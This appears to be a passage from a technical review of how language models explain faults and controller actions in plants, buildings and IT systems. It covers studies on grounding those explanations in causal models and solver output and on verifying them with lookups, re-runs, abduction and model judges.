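### Official guidance for plants

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued joint advice on AI in *operational technology*, the equipment and software that control physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that companies typically use language models in business systems, on data exported from the plant, and run simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. This may be one reason evidence from control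 rooms is scarce.

The agencies warn that AI can give operators plausible but false information for their decisions. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. That conclusion still allows a model to explain an alarm to a person who then makes the safety decision.

CISA advises operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, so that people can validate the output. That documentation could be a controller's log if a language model is narrating the controller's decision, or a self-explanation if the model made the decision itself. A self-explanation may omit the real reason, but the advice doesn't distinguish between the two. The agencies recognise that explanation tools mainly serve developers, and they call it an open question whether the tools would be adequate for plants.

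The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, which staff can do whether or not the explanation is faithful. For example, an operator who reads that a pump has failed can put a hand on the casing. The agencies also recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI systems, which would let an investigator see what the model received and what the operator read.

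### A better field record

Logs alone would not be enough to tell whether explanations mislead people. If a model blamed the network for an online shop's checkout failure when the real cause was a faulty disk, a useful record would contain the exact text the engineer saw and the data available to the model at that moment. Ghosh and colleagues save the original alert and the responses to queries because data expire and later changes to a system can alter what the data mean.

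The record would also contain the engineer's best guess before reading the explanation, and what the engineer checked and did afterwards. Without these, nobody can tell whether the explanation changed the decision. Writing down a guess takes time during an outage, so a company might ask for it only in minor incidents.

Someone who has not read the model's explanation should then determine the cause, preferably by reproducing the failure in a test system. The reviewer would score the cause and the links separately and note whether the explanation would have led to a wrong action. Incidents without a settled cause should stay in the count as a separate group, and so should cases where the engineer caught the error in time.

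A company could measure the effect of explanations on repair times by choosing at random which minor incidents get one immediately and which get it ten minutes later, which would avoid comparing easy incidents with hard ones. Rare harm would still take a long time to measure. If one explanation in 200 led to a harmful action, a company with 1,000 incidents a year would expect about five cases a year. A plant with 30 incidents a year would expect one case every six or seven years, so plants would have to pool their records.

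## Building explanations from causal models and solver output

Many of the errors in the tests so far arose because a language model had to find a cause as well as describe it. With *grounding*, another program works out the cause from physical equations, the controller's own optimisation or statistics, and the language model only puts it into words. In the greenhouse, a grounded model would receive the predicted peak of 28°C and the limit of 25°C, so it would not have to guess why the cooling started.

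### Diagnosis from balance equations

In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, an early example from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) had GPT-4 explain the output of PRO-AID, which diagnoses faults by comparing sensor readings with physical equations. The equations describe a healthy plant and follow from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. According to the nuclear industry publication NEI Magazine, the digital model of the plant comes from its piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how pipes, equipment and sensors connect.

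Take a heat exchanger in which a hot stream warms a cold one. If both streams flow at the same rate and no heat escapes, the hot stream cools by as many degrees as the cold one warms. The difference between the two sides of such an equation is called a *residual*:

r = (hot inlet − hot outlet) − (cold outlet − cold inlet)

Suppose the hot stream cools from 300°C to 200°C and the cold one warms from 140°C to 240°C. Then r = 100 − 100 = 0. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads ten degrees too high, the hot stream seems to cool by only 90 degrees, and r = −10. The nonzero r shows that something in the equation is wrong, but any of the four thermometers could be at fault, or the exchanger may be losing heat.

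To narrow this down, PRO-AID computes several residuals that depend on different sensors. Some replace a thermometer with a *virtual sensor*, a value calculated from other readings.

Dave and colleagues tried the system on equipment that purifies liquid sodium. Staff added 10°C to the reading of thermometer TC 117, at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, residuals R1, R2, R3, R5 and R6, which all use TC 117, had moved away from zero. R3, R5 and R6 are versions of R2 that each replace one of the other three thermometers, so a fault in one of those thermometers should have left one of these residuals at zero. R4 did stay at zero, presumably because it is the version that replaces TC 117. PRO-AID could therefore identify TC 117 as the faulty sensor.

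GPT-4 named the right sensor and listed the residuals behind the diagnosis, so an operator can retrace the reasoning. When asked why the other faults were ruled out, it answered that they would have triggered different residuals. This is correct but doesn't specify which residual rules out which fault. GPT-4 also listed the excluded faults by number, from F1 to F9, but omitted F5, so an operator could not tell whether F5 was still possible.

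GPT-4's comments on individual sensors were less well grounded, because it had to interpret statistics itself. It wrote that a healthy thermometer's readings were "becoming less consistent over time" but concluded that the thermometer was working normally. For TC 117, it treated a growing spread in readings as a sign of a fault. Both conclusions were right, but an operator could not learn from these comments how to tell a healthy sensor from a faulty one. Dave and colleagues demonstrated the system on a single fault and did not measure how often its explanations were correct.

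### Finding the reason for a controller's action

An operator may also ask why a controller acted when nothing is broken. Hierarchical Causal Abduction, the method that Naagarajan and colleagues illustrate with the greenhouse, answers this question using three sources of evidence. GPT-4o writes the explanation only after other programs have chosen the reason.

The first source is a causal graph with a sign on each arrow. Some signs are conditional. For example, ventilation lowers humidity only if the outside air is drier. The program follows the arrows forwards from a forecast to the limits the system may breach, and backwards from a limit to whatever is pushing the system towards it. Experts need one to two weeks to build a graph for a new system. Naagarajan and colleagues automatically extracted a graph for a building from its equations. Of the arrows in the extracted graph, 83 percent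 were right, but it lacked more than half of the arrows in the experts' graph.

The second source is the solver, the program that computes the controller's best action. Along with the action, it can return a *multiplier* for each limit, which measures how much the cost would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. Suppose it is 10°C outside and heating a building costs €3 an hour for each degree above that. The rooms must stay between 20°C and 25°C. The cheapest choice is 20°C, which costs €30 an hour. With a lower limit of 19°C, it would cost €27, so

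multiplier of the lower limit = (30 − 27) / 1 = 3

Raising the upper limit to 26°C would save nothing, so its multiplier is 0. The lower limit therefore makes the controller heat the building.

Multipliers depend on the units of measurement. The same multiplier would be 1.7 per degree Fahrenheit, and it is not directly comparable with a multiplier per kilowatt. Solvers also return tiny non-zero values for limits that have no effect. Naagarajan and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each variable, ignore multipliers below it, and divide the others by their thresholds before comparing them.

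The greenhouse's comfort limits don't have multipliers, because the controller may exceed them, with a penalty added to the objective it minimizes. The program instead removes the penalties one at a time and solves the problem again after each removal.

The third source is three months of operating records. An algorithm called PCMCI searches them for links with delays of up to 12 hours. It tests whether an earlier value of one variable is still associated with a later value of another after allowing for other likely causes. In the greenhouse, it linked the outdoor temperature to heating two hours later. To explain a new action, the program checks whether the outdoor temperature two hours earlier was unusual.

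The controller uses only the current state and the forecast, so changing the two-hour-old temperature in a re-run would not change the heating. An explanation that cites that temperature describes how the controller has tended to behave in similar weather, not why it made this decision.

The program then tests five possible reasons in a fixed order and reports the first one that the evidence supports:

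1. **Safety:** the action depends on a limit.
2. **Optimisation:** more than 70 percent of the alternatives it tries are impossible.
3. **Prediction:** without the action, the system would later break a limit.
4. **Economics:** the action saves more than 5 percent.
5. **History:** more than half of the learned earlier causes were unusual.

For the first reason, the program uses the necessity test: it relaxes the limit and runs the controller again.

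The fixed order can hide a reason that matters to the operator. If a building's controller cools the rooms early both to respect a temperature limit and to avoid a high electricity price, the program reports the limit as the main reason. An operator who could change the cooling schedule would want to know about the price too. The program also gives each reason a confidence between 0.82 and 0.95, but these values are preset for each type of reason and don't reflect the strength of the evidence in each case.

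In one published example, a greenhouse is at 21.9°C at 7:45 a.m. The forecast is for 5°C outside and no sun, and the controller sets the heating to 70 percent. With heating, the greenhouse would be at 20.2°C at 10:30, but without it the temperature would fall to 17.5°C, below the 18°C limit. The explanation gives the forecast, the limit and the result without heating, so an operator can see why the controller is heating a greenhouse that is still warm. For a similar case, Naagarajan and colleagues show an explanation from LIME, a general method that varies a model's inputs to estimate which ones matter. That explanation cites only the low indoor and outdoor temperatures.

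However, the first explanation gives 18°C as the hard safety limit. In the controller's specification, 18°C is the edge of the comfort range and the hard limit is 14°C. An operator short of fuel might accept 17.5°C for a morning, but the explanation makes this look dangerous. The evidence for the example already had the wrong label, so a narrator that copied it perfectly would have made the same mistake.

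### How good the controller explanations are

Naagarajan and colleagues tested the method on the greenhouse, a building and the Tennessee Eastman chemical process. The table gives their accuracy score, which depends partly on similarity to human-written answers.

| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the causal graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
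| Without lagged discovery | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| Best other competing method | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.378 |

The headline result is a 54 percent improvement over LIME in the greenhouse, but LIME is a weak competitor here because it doesn't use the forecast. The improvement over the best competing method is 34 percent in the greenhouse and 7 percent in the chemical process.

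Naagarajan and colleagues conclude that all three sources are essential because removing any one of them lowers accuracy by 32 to 37 percent, but that range applies only to the greenhouse. In the building, the losses were 35 to 49 percent. In the chemical process, removing the graph or the multipliers lowered accuracy by less than 4 percent, and removing lagged discovery slightly improved it. The comfort limits in the greenhouse have no multipliers, so it is also unclear what "without multipliers" means there.

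After Naagarajan and colleagues set the multiplier thresholds separately for each system, accuracy rose to 0.894 in the building and 0.880 in the chemical process. They compare these scores with the greenhouse's 0.478, but the greenhouse has no calibrated result. They also write that using greenhouse thresholds in the building lowers accuracy by at most 1 percent, which contradicts their finding that calibration more than doubled the building's score. The calibrated scores are therefore weak evidence until someone reproduces them.

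Seven experts (four control engineers, two psychologists and a mathematician) also rated the explanations. They gave average scores of 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness, but hardly agreed with each other on accuracy (an agreement score of 0.12, where 1 is perfect). In direct comparisons, they preferred the method to LIME 68 percent of the time for identifying the root cause and 62 percent for supporting decisions. This suggests that the explanations are better than LIME's, but not that they are good enough for a control room.

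The method also sometimes makes the mistake it was designed to prevent, describing a preventive action as a response to current conditions. Naagarajan and colleagues report that this misattribution reached 45 percent in the greenhouse, 30 percent in the chemical process and 15 percent in the building. It happens partly because lagged discovery has too few examples of rare events, such as a monthly cold snap. The researchers call these errors of emphasis rather than physical mistakes, but falsely explaining the greenhouse cooling as "it is too hot" would be an error of this kind.

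### Causes found in a building's records

Many systems have years of sensor data but no usable equations. Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and Ramnath (2025), in *InsightBuild*, looked for the causes of unusual energy use in offices with *Granger tests*. These tests check whether the past of one variable, x, helps to predict another, y, better than y's own past does. They compare two equations:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + a₃y(t−3) + error

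y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + a₃y(t−3) + b₁x(t−1) + b₂x(t−2) + b₃x(t−3) + error

If the second equation predicts clearly better, the program draws an arrow from x to y. It then removes some arrows that an indirect route could explain. Finally, it ranks the remaining causes of energy use and passes up to three of them to the language model Llama 2.

One variable can help to predict another without causing it. If a timer turns on an office's lights at seven and its ventilation at eight, the lights help to predict the ventilation's energy use, but leaving them off would not reduce it. Similarly, the greenhouse controller uses a forecast to start cooling before the sun comes out. Past cooling therefore helps to predict sunshine, and a Granger test could produce an arrow from the cooling system to the sun.

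Links can also arise by chance. Guha Neogi and colleagues ran each test on about 24 measurements and accepted a link if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. In a building with 100 irrelevant sensors, about five would pass as causes of energy use. Keeping only the top three reduces this problem, but some of those three may still be due to chance.

The system's top-ranked cause matched the experts' label in 84.7 percent of 200 cases from Google offices and 80.0 percent of 60 cases from an office in Berkeley. A language model without the causal analysis matched the label in 61.3 and 57.0 percent of cases, respectively. The experts based their labels on maintenance logs and operating records, so the scores measure agreement with their judgement, not the effect of removing a cause.

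Having a language model put the causes into words made people much happier with the answers but hardly improved accuracy. When the program gave only the name of the top cause, it was right 82.0 percent of the time, and facility managers rated it 2.1 out of 5. The full explanations were rated 4.2 on the Google data. Guha Neogi and colleagues also gave the language model three variables chosen at random, and it still named the expert's cause in 65.3 percent of cases. They don't explain how, but the model may have learned which causes are common and named them regardless of its input. In that case, it wasn't only putting the causes it received into words.

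### Leaving the last judgement to the model

In some grounded systems, the language model still has to choose between causes. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on the 335 failures in the original OpenRCA benchmark. Ordinary code first reduces the metrics, traces and logs to a few *evidence cards*. Each card describes one anomaly in one component and lists its start time, the measurements that show it, and the kinds of fault that could explain it. The model can look up more detail but cannot write its own analysis code.

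In one telecom failure, the code produced six cards, which described two databases with brief spikes in connections just after 4:00, two slow containers (isolated units in which programs run), and two machines with busy processors. The service as a whole only got worse at 4:19, so the model dismissed the database spikes as too early. One container was slower than the other, and its processor load had been high since 4:19. Another container on the same machine was healthy, which pointed to a fault in the slower container rather than in the machine. The model correctly concluded that the slower container had a processor fault.

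With evidence cards, two recent models were right in 43.9 and 40.6 percent of cases, compared with at most 15.2 percent for the same models with earlier methods. Some of this improvement may come from people describing each system's layout and possible faults to the program in advance. Gopal and Krishnan reached 36 percent on one installation of the online market by adding system-specific rules to a prompt, while EviRCA reached 28 to 30 percent on both installations together. The studies used different models, so they don't show which approach is better.

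Wang and colleagues also examined the model's failures on single-fault cases. In 22.5 percent of these, the true cause never appeared on a card, so the model had no evidence for it. In another 35 percent, the true cause did appear, but the model blamed a component that had a stronger anomaly and was only affected by the fault. The model chose the wrong type of fault in 21 percent and got the propagation path wrong in 14 percent. The study scored only the diagnoses, so it doesn't show how faithful an accompanying explanation would be.

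In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated chemical plant, the model must choose candidates from a catalogue of known faults, give the evidence for and against each, and suggest checks to distinguish between them. The evidence and checks are useful to an operator even if the first candidate is wrong. In 20 scenarios, some with several faults, GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first 18 times, GPT-5 nano 15 times, and a simple symptom-matching program 14 times. All three had a true fault among their top three candidates every time. Most of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a pressure sensor that gives wrong readings.

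The model has the least freedom when engineers have already written down both the fault and the response. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* describes a program that extracts a table of 15 rows, covering eight faults, from a database of plant knowledge. GPT-4o mini turned each row into a short text for operators, under instructions not to invent thresholds, equipment or equipment labels. The researchers found no invented equipment or faults, but they judged the texts only qualitatively and gave no error rate. The model also wrote a formal rule for each row. Every rule used only terms from the database, so none could refer to unknown equipment, but a rule could still connect a real valve to the wrong fault.

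The table, the texts and the rules all come from the same database, which keeps them consistent, but an error in the database will appear in all three. An operator who checks a text against the table could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Causes added in the wording

Guha Neogi and colleagues argue that explicit causal analysis reduces invention, and their comparison with an ungrounded model supports this. But their own example still contains an invented claim. One office used 35 percent more energy at two in the afternoon. The language model received two causes, more people in one zone and a higher temperature there. It wrote that the chiller had therefore run at higher capacity, which was not in its input, and the flow of chilled water had not changed. Warmer returning water could still have made the chiller work harder, but the input contained no evidence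 of this. A facility manager who believed the explanation might inspect the chiller unnecessarily.

A language model can also replace its input with general knowledge. In *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems*, Zhang and Chen (2024) used *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. In their example, the outdoor temperature had a negative Shapley value, meaning it lowered the predicted cooling for that hour. But the language model wrote that higher outdoor temperatures require more cooling. This is true of buildings but doesn't explain the prediction, and an operator could conclude that the outdoor temperature had raised the prediction when it had lowered it. Zhang and Chen present the text as a good example of the language model's knowledge of building physics.

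*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found the same problem in explanations of decisions about people. Models received the direction and importance of each factor behind a decision, but some errors occurred because the models' prior associations overrode this information. In a set of credit decisions, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, although it sounds like a disadvantage. Of all the errors about a factor's direction, 86 percent presented a favourable factor as a reason for an unfavourable decision.

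Some effects in a plant are also counterintuitive. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the reaction absorbs heat, and fresh feed helps keep the reactor cool. So when the reactor pressure first becomes dangerous, the protective system stops the heating but leaves the feed running. An explanation based on the assumption that less feed means less pressure could easily give the wrong reason for leaving the feed on, even if the narrator has the right graph.

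Wording may change which causes an explanation names. Naagarajan and colleagues had a fixed template and several language models word the same evidence for 67 greenhouse cases. The first cause named was right in 71 percent of the template's texts and 90 percent of GPT-4o's. Among the first three causes, 89 percent were right with the template but only 61 percent with GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have named fewer than three causes in some texts, which would lower its 61 percent. But the scores would have been the same if the models had only reworded the evidence. Naagarajan and colleagues still conclude that correctness comes from the evidence, not the language model, because another measure of how well the texts ranked the causes varied little.

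Better models invent less but can still cite the wrong evidence for their claims. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) gave three models the complete output of a program that recommends credit cards. Before any correction, 80.3 percent of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed an automatic check. The check also rejects harmless differences, such as 2400.0 for 2400.00, so a failed claim is not necessarily false. In 150 explanations, Sonnet gave no wrong numbers and cited only one piece of evidence that didn't exist, but 985 of its claims cited the wrong type of evidence. In a control room, a similar error would be to report a pump's speed correctly but cite it as evidence that a valve is stuck.

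### Wrong graphs and missing faults

An explanation can only be as faithful to the system as the causes it is built from, even if the wording conveys those causes perfectly. If engineers installed a bypass pipe around a heat exchanger but didn't update the drawing, a causal graph based on the drawing would have no arrow for the bypass. If the bypass valve then leaked, an explanation from the graph would attribute the temperature change to something else, and the operator could still trace every step of that explanation to an official document.

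Re-running the controller does not reveal such errors because it uses the same plant model as the original decision. It can confirm that the controller acted because it predicted 28°C, but not that the greenhouse would have reached 28°C. Naagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference between the plant and the model can invalidate their counterfactual checks.

Their accuracy score may not reveal a wrong graph either. When they deliberately flipped 10 to 20 percent of the arrows in a graph, the score fell by at most about 12.5 percent. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the score is poor at detecting reversed effects, which are among the worst errors an operator could read in an explanation.

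A closed list of faults creates a different problem, because a model that must choose from it can't name a fault that isn't there. The model would have to pick the most similar fault on the list, and could then give the operator real readings as evidence for it. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulator can produce 18 kinds of fault, but the plant's knowledge graph contains only 16. The correct fault was always in their system's top three, but all ten faults they tested were in the graph, so the tests don't show how the system handles unlisted faults. EviRCA also relies on closed lists, and its program has the number of faults in each case, which an on-call engineer would not have.

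PRO-AID's equations offer partial protection because they describe the healthy plant, so even an unknown fault can push a residual away from zero and show that something is wrong. If the pattern of residuals matches no known fault, the program could report that, along with the sensors and equipment involved. But an unknown fault may produce the same pattern as a known one, and the operator would then receive a precise, well-supported explanation of the wrong fault.

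Researchers could measure this risk with the simulators they already have. They would remove one fault from the catalogue, inject it, and count how often the system reports an unknown fault and how often it confidently names another. Repeating this for every fault would show which faults are most easily mistaken for others, and operators could then learn which diagnoses to doubt.

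## Checking an explanation before anyone acts on it

A language model can add a false causal link to an explanation even when another program diagnoses the cause, and that diagnosis may also be wrong. *Verification* means testing the claims in a finished explanation against data, a causal graph or a simulator.

Suppose the online shop's checkout page fails at lunchtime and a language model gives this diagnosis: "A rush of customers at 12:01 pushed the database to 96 percent load by 12:02. This slowed the order service, and checkout began to fail at 12:04." An engineer who believed it might turn customers away or rent more servers. But the number of customers rose by only a tenth, as it does every lunchtime. Most of the extra load comes from a stock report that started at 12:00, which the engineer doesn't know about yet. Stopping the report would fix checkout.

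### Looking up the claims

A checker first splits the diagnosis into claims it can test separately. Three are about events: customer numbers rose at 12:01, the database reached 96 percent load by 12:02, and checkout began to fail at 12:04. The other three are about links: the customers overloaded the database, the database slowed the order service, and the order service slowed checkout. Only the first link is false. A single verdict on the whole diagnosis would either accept that link or reject the five true claims along with it.

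*REPORT-OPS* (2026) describes a reporting system for supercomputers that marks each claim as supported, qualified, contradicted or unsupported. An operator needs to know whether the data contradict a claim or just fail to support it, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

The checker then looks up the cited data. All three events are in the shop's records, so they pass. A lookup would have caught a load of 69 percent written as 96, or an alert that never existed. It misses the misleading word "rush" because the rise was real, and only a comparison with other days would show that it was normal.

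Klymenko tested a strict version of this check on explanations of sensor readings. An explanation reaches the operator only if it has the right format and at most 80 words, names the cause that the detection programs chose, asserts no other cause, recommends a check that suits the cause, and contains only numbers from the evidence. A number x with d decimals passes if the evidence contains a number a such that

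|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

An explanation may round numbers from the evidence. If the evidence contains 4.23, the explanation may give 4.2 but not 4.3. When an explanation breaks any rule, the operator instead gets a fixed template with the cause and evidence filled in.

Of 1,300 explanations from four small models, 1,296 passed the check, and the other four failed only because they lacked a closing bracket. The models had the rules in their prompts and almost always followed them, so the check caught no false statement in this test. Klymenko argues that the check is still worth having because its guarantees hold even if someone later changes the model or the prompt.

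Klymenko then read 50 of the explanations that had passed and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The other four named a kind of instrument fault that the evidence didn't show, such as a constant bias in a sensor whose noise had grown. With a sample this small, the true share of unfaithful explanations could be between about 3 and 19 percent. Klymenko, who built the system, was the only rater.

The rule against asserting another cause relies on a list of phrases, so it can miss unusual wording. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, propose combining formal logic with a neural network's analysis of meaning, so that each catches some of what the other misses.

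### Testing the links

The quickest test of a link is whether the cause came before the effect. The shop's diagnosis passes, because customer numbers rose at 12:01, the load peaked at 12:02 and checkout failed at 12:04. It would have failed if the extra requests had begun at 12:05, when customers whose orders had failed were trying again. The test can't rule out coincidences, because anything else that happened at 12:01 would also pass. It is also unreliable when events are closer together than the measurements. If the shop records load once a minute, nobody can tell which of two changes within the same minute came first.

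Models seldom omit this test. Among the wrong diagnoses that Lu and colleagues examined, 4.0 percent of Sonnet's and 8.7 percent of Qwen's lacked it, so requiring it would correct few diagnoses.

Next, the checker looks for each link on the system map. The map shows that checkout depends on the order service, which depends on the database, so the last two links pass. The first is less clear, because customers reach the database only through the website and the order service. A strict program would reject the link for skipping those steps, though the omission is harmless. The map check catches links between unconnected parts, but a wrong diagnosis can easily pass it, as many did in Riddell and colleagues' tests. The map also won't show the stock report as a possible cause if nobody has added it.

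A stronger test compares the explanation with the incident's telemetry (its metrics, logs and traces). Suppose the order service's database queries took 20 milliseconds each before noon and 900 afterwards, and nearly all of checkout's delay came from waiting for the order service. This supports the last two links. The first link, from extra customers to database load, must also account for the size of the change. The database was at 50 percent load before noon, and a tenth more customers should have raised that to about 55 percent, but it reached 96. A check that only confirmed that both numbers rose would miss this discrepancy.

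A checker that misreads the data could still confirm a link in the wrong direction.

### DiagGuard

Lu and colleagues built a tool called DiagGuard, which prompts a model to do more of this checking. Neither of its two parts has access to the right answer. Before the model's first query, the *Grounder* gives it an overview of what the data contain, so that it doesn't overlook, say, the storage machines. The *Verifier* also gives the model a list, before the investigation, of things that models often skip or misread. After the model drafts a verdict, the Verifier makes it reconcile the verdict with the evidence it has gathered, so the model is checking its own diagnosis.

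An agent had blamed a noisy advertising service for a problem caused by a slow disk. With DiagGuard, the same agent went on to examine the storage machines and found the disk.

DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of framework, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one of them, since 12 of the combinations were tested on a set of only 57 failures. On that set, the smallest gain was two more correct diagnoses and the largest was 20, for a framework that had been right in just two cases before. The other two combinations were tested on a set of 400 failures and gained 6.5 and 9.0 points.

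The explanations improved too. On the set of 57 failures, the score for links (Edge F1) rose in 11 of 12 combinations, with a median increase of 0.10. The median increase in the score for components (Node F1) was 0.06. Some of this improvement may come from the higher accuracy, since correct diagnoses tend to come with better paths.

The share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3 to 44.7 percent, so an operator would still often read a link that the model had not tested. The share where the model abandoned a data source after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1 to 4.7 percent. But the share with misread telemetry rose from 11.8 to 13.6 percent, which could be chance. Lu and colleagues suggest that DiagGuard gets models to collect more evidence without fixing how they interpret it. A model that misreads a measurement while diagnosing a fault is likely to misread it again when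 checking the diagnosis.

To separate the two parts, the researchers ran each version five times on the 400 failures with the model Doubao.

| Version | Correct | Tokens per failure | Cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 43.5% | 177,000 | $0.09 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 344,000 | $0.17 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | 212,000 | $0.10 |
| Both parts | 52.5% | 319,000 | $0.16 |

The Grounder improved results slightly more than the Verifier did, with a fraction of the added overhead, and using both gives roughly the sum of their separate gains. The experiment doesn't separate the Verifier's initial advice from its check of the finished verdict, so it is unclear how much the check contributes. Even with both parts, nearly half of the diagnoses were wrong.

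### Running the system again

A re-run can expose a coincidence that passes the other checks. The engineer replays the lunchtime requests in a copy of the shop and first confirms that the failure occurs there too. If the copy doesn't run the stock report, checkout works normally despite the lunchtime customers, which already shows that the diagnosis left something out. If the copy does run the report, checkout fails. The engineer then removes the extra customers. The load falls only from 96 to about 91 percent and checkout still fails, so the customers were not the cause.

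Like any counterfactual re-run, this test can wrongly rule out a cause when a second cause is enough to produce the failure on its own. Its accuracy also depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

Power grids have good simulators because planners already use *solvers*, programs that calculate voltages and flows from the physics of the network. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* proposes that an assistant show an operator a number only if a trusted tool computed it and it passed a check against physical laws and operating limits. The tutorial calls this check a verification gate. If a result fails, the assistant tries again a limited number of times or reports that it could not find an answer.

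The tutorial compares assistants built this way with language models working alone. In scheduling electric car charging, the assistant with a solver matched the best possible schedule and reduced the energy that cars failed to receive by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5. Another assistant tried to repair 39 cases in which losing a piece of equipment would push the grid outside its limits. It succeeded in 17 and cut total violations by 52.3 percent. In cases like the other 22, the gate should at least keep a failed repair from being reported to the operator as a success.

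A gate of this kind checks the results of a recommendation but not the reasons given for it. Suppose an assistant recommends disconnecting line A and lowering a generator's output "because disconnecting line A relieves line B". The solver may confirm that line B is within its limit after both steps, even though lowering the generator's output was enough by itself. To test the reason, the assistant would have to run the solver again with line A connected and the generator's output still lowered. If line B stays within its limit, the reason is false.

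### Looking for a better explanation

Another way to test a diagnosis is to look for a rival that explains the evidence better. Inferring the best available explanation from the evidence is called *abduction*. *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* (Galitsky, 2025) gives the example of someone who sees a wet lawn and infers that it rained. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since a sprinkler could also have wet the lawn.

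Galitsky's method treats a model's explanation as a hypothesis. A logic program derives what else would have to be true for the explanation to hold and searches for support. A second step, *counter-abduction*, generates rival hypotheses. If a rival accounts for the evidence better or with fewer contradictions, the explanation fails and the model must revise it.

A tenth more customers could have raised the load from 50 to 96 percent only if each of them caused far more work than usual, and nothing in the records supports that. The stock report explains both the timing and the size of the rise if its queries are heavy, and the engineer can test this by pausing the report.

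Galitsky and Rybalov (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control*, applied the method to explanations of plant faults such as restricted pumps, sticking valves and runaway reactors. Their version also uses operators' notes and alarm logs, giving main statements more weight than supporting remarks. On their own set of 500 scenarios, the method substantially reduced false explanations. It was especially helpful in "easy-but-wrong" cases, where an attractive explanation contradicts the plant's recorded data.

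Operators most need help in such cases, so the result is promising. But a logic program can reason only from the rules it has been given, so its rival explanations may omit a fault that those rules don't cover. Weighting the notes could also backfire if an operator's main statement is confident but wrong.

The system in *REPORT-OPS* uses a library of possible explanations, each with the evidence it requires. Before it can report that a supercomputer is quiet because users have submitted little work, it must confirm that demand is low and rule out stronger explanations such as an outage, maintenance, scheduling problems or bad data. A high plausibility score from a language model can't make up for missing evidence. A similar rule for the shop could allow "a rush of customers" as an explanation only when there are more customers than normal for that hour. Somebody would have to write the rule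 first, but it would catch the false diagnosis without a simulator.

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, present a system that keeps several hypotheses open during an investigation. It splits each hypothesis into claims, and AI agents with different specialities judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The score of a hypothesis h is

Score(h) = sum over its claims of (supporting judgements − contradicting judgements)

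Suppose each claim gets one judgement, and the evidence supports two of the claims behind "a rush of customers" and contradicts one. That hypothesis scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the evidence supports all three claims behind "the stock report", that hypothesis scores 3 and ranks higher. Bi and colleagues point out that the score is not a probability. It also gives an advantage to hypotheses with more claims, since every supported claim adds a point.

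In a test on 66 real incidents from a large data centre, the final diagnoses from the JustDiag system scored 57.7, compared with 51.0 for the same system without this procedure. GPT-5.4, a language model, scored the diagnoses by comparing them with accounts written by engineers.

A smaller test on ten incidents suggests that judging the claims matters more than having hypotheses compete. The score fell from 53.6 to 45.9 without the judging and rose to 55.8 without the competition, though either difference could be due to chance with so few incidents. Bi and colleagues see the competition mainly as a safeguard against settling on an answer too early.

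### Language models as judges

Many of these checks need someone to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a causal claim. People are too slow to do this for every explanation, so developers often give the job to a second language model.

Language models used as judges can agree well with people. GPT-5's agreement score of 0.92 in Riddell and colleagues' study depended on careful design. The researchers gave the judge definitions and examples of each reasoning failure, set the steps it followed, and required evidence for its labels. They also chose a judge from outside the models under test, since models may rate their own output more highly. But reviewers checked only 30 runs, and these already carried the judge's labels, which may have influenced them.

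Lu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 label the purpose of 92,501 database queries. Two reviewers checked a sample of 1,000 labels and agreed with each other on 98 percent, with a kappa of 0.73. After settling their disagreements, they accepted 96 percent of the model's labels. This is a good result, but labelling a query's purpose is easier than checking a causal explanation, because a judge can recognise that a query searches a log for errors without knowing whether those errors caused the outage.

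A judge can also make the same mistakes as the system it is judging. In Klymenko's experiment, four models diagnosed the same incidents as the detection programs, using the same evidence. Judging by the published figures, the programs got 26 incidents wrong, and Llama 3.2 and the largest Qwen model each made the same mistake in 25 of them, while a smaller Qwen model did so in 17. The models hadn't seen the programs' verdicts, so the evidence probably misled both.

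The smaller Qwen model was the best at detecting the programs' mistakes, but it would have been a poor second opinion. It disagreed with the programs 98 times, and the programs were right in 89 of those cases. An operator who investigated every disagreement would have found about one real mistake for every eleven disagreements.

All four judges were small models, and a stronger one would probably raise fewer false alarms. But no judge can detect a signal that is missing from its evidence, as in some of the failures Gopal and Krishnan studied. In such cases, a second source of data, such as another sensor, may help more than a second model.

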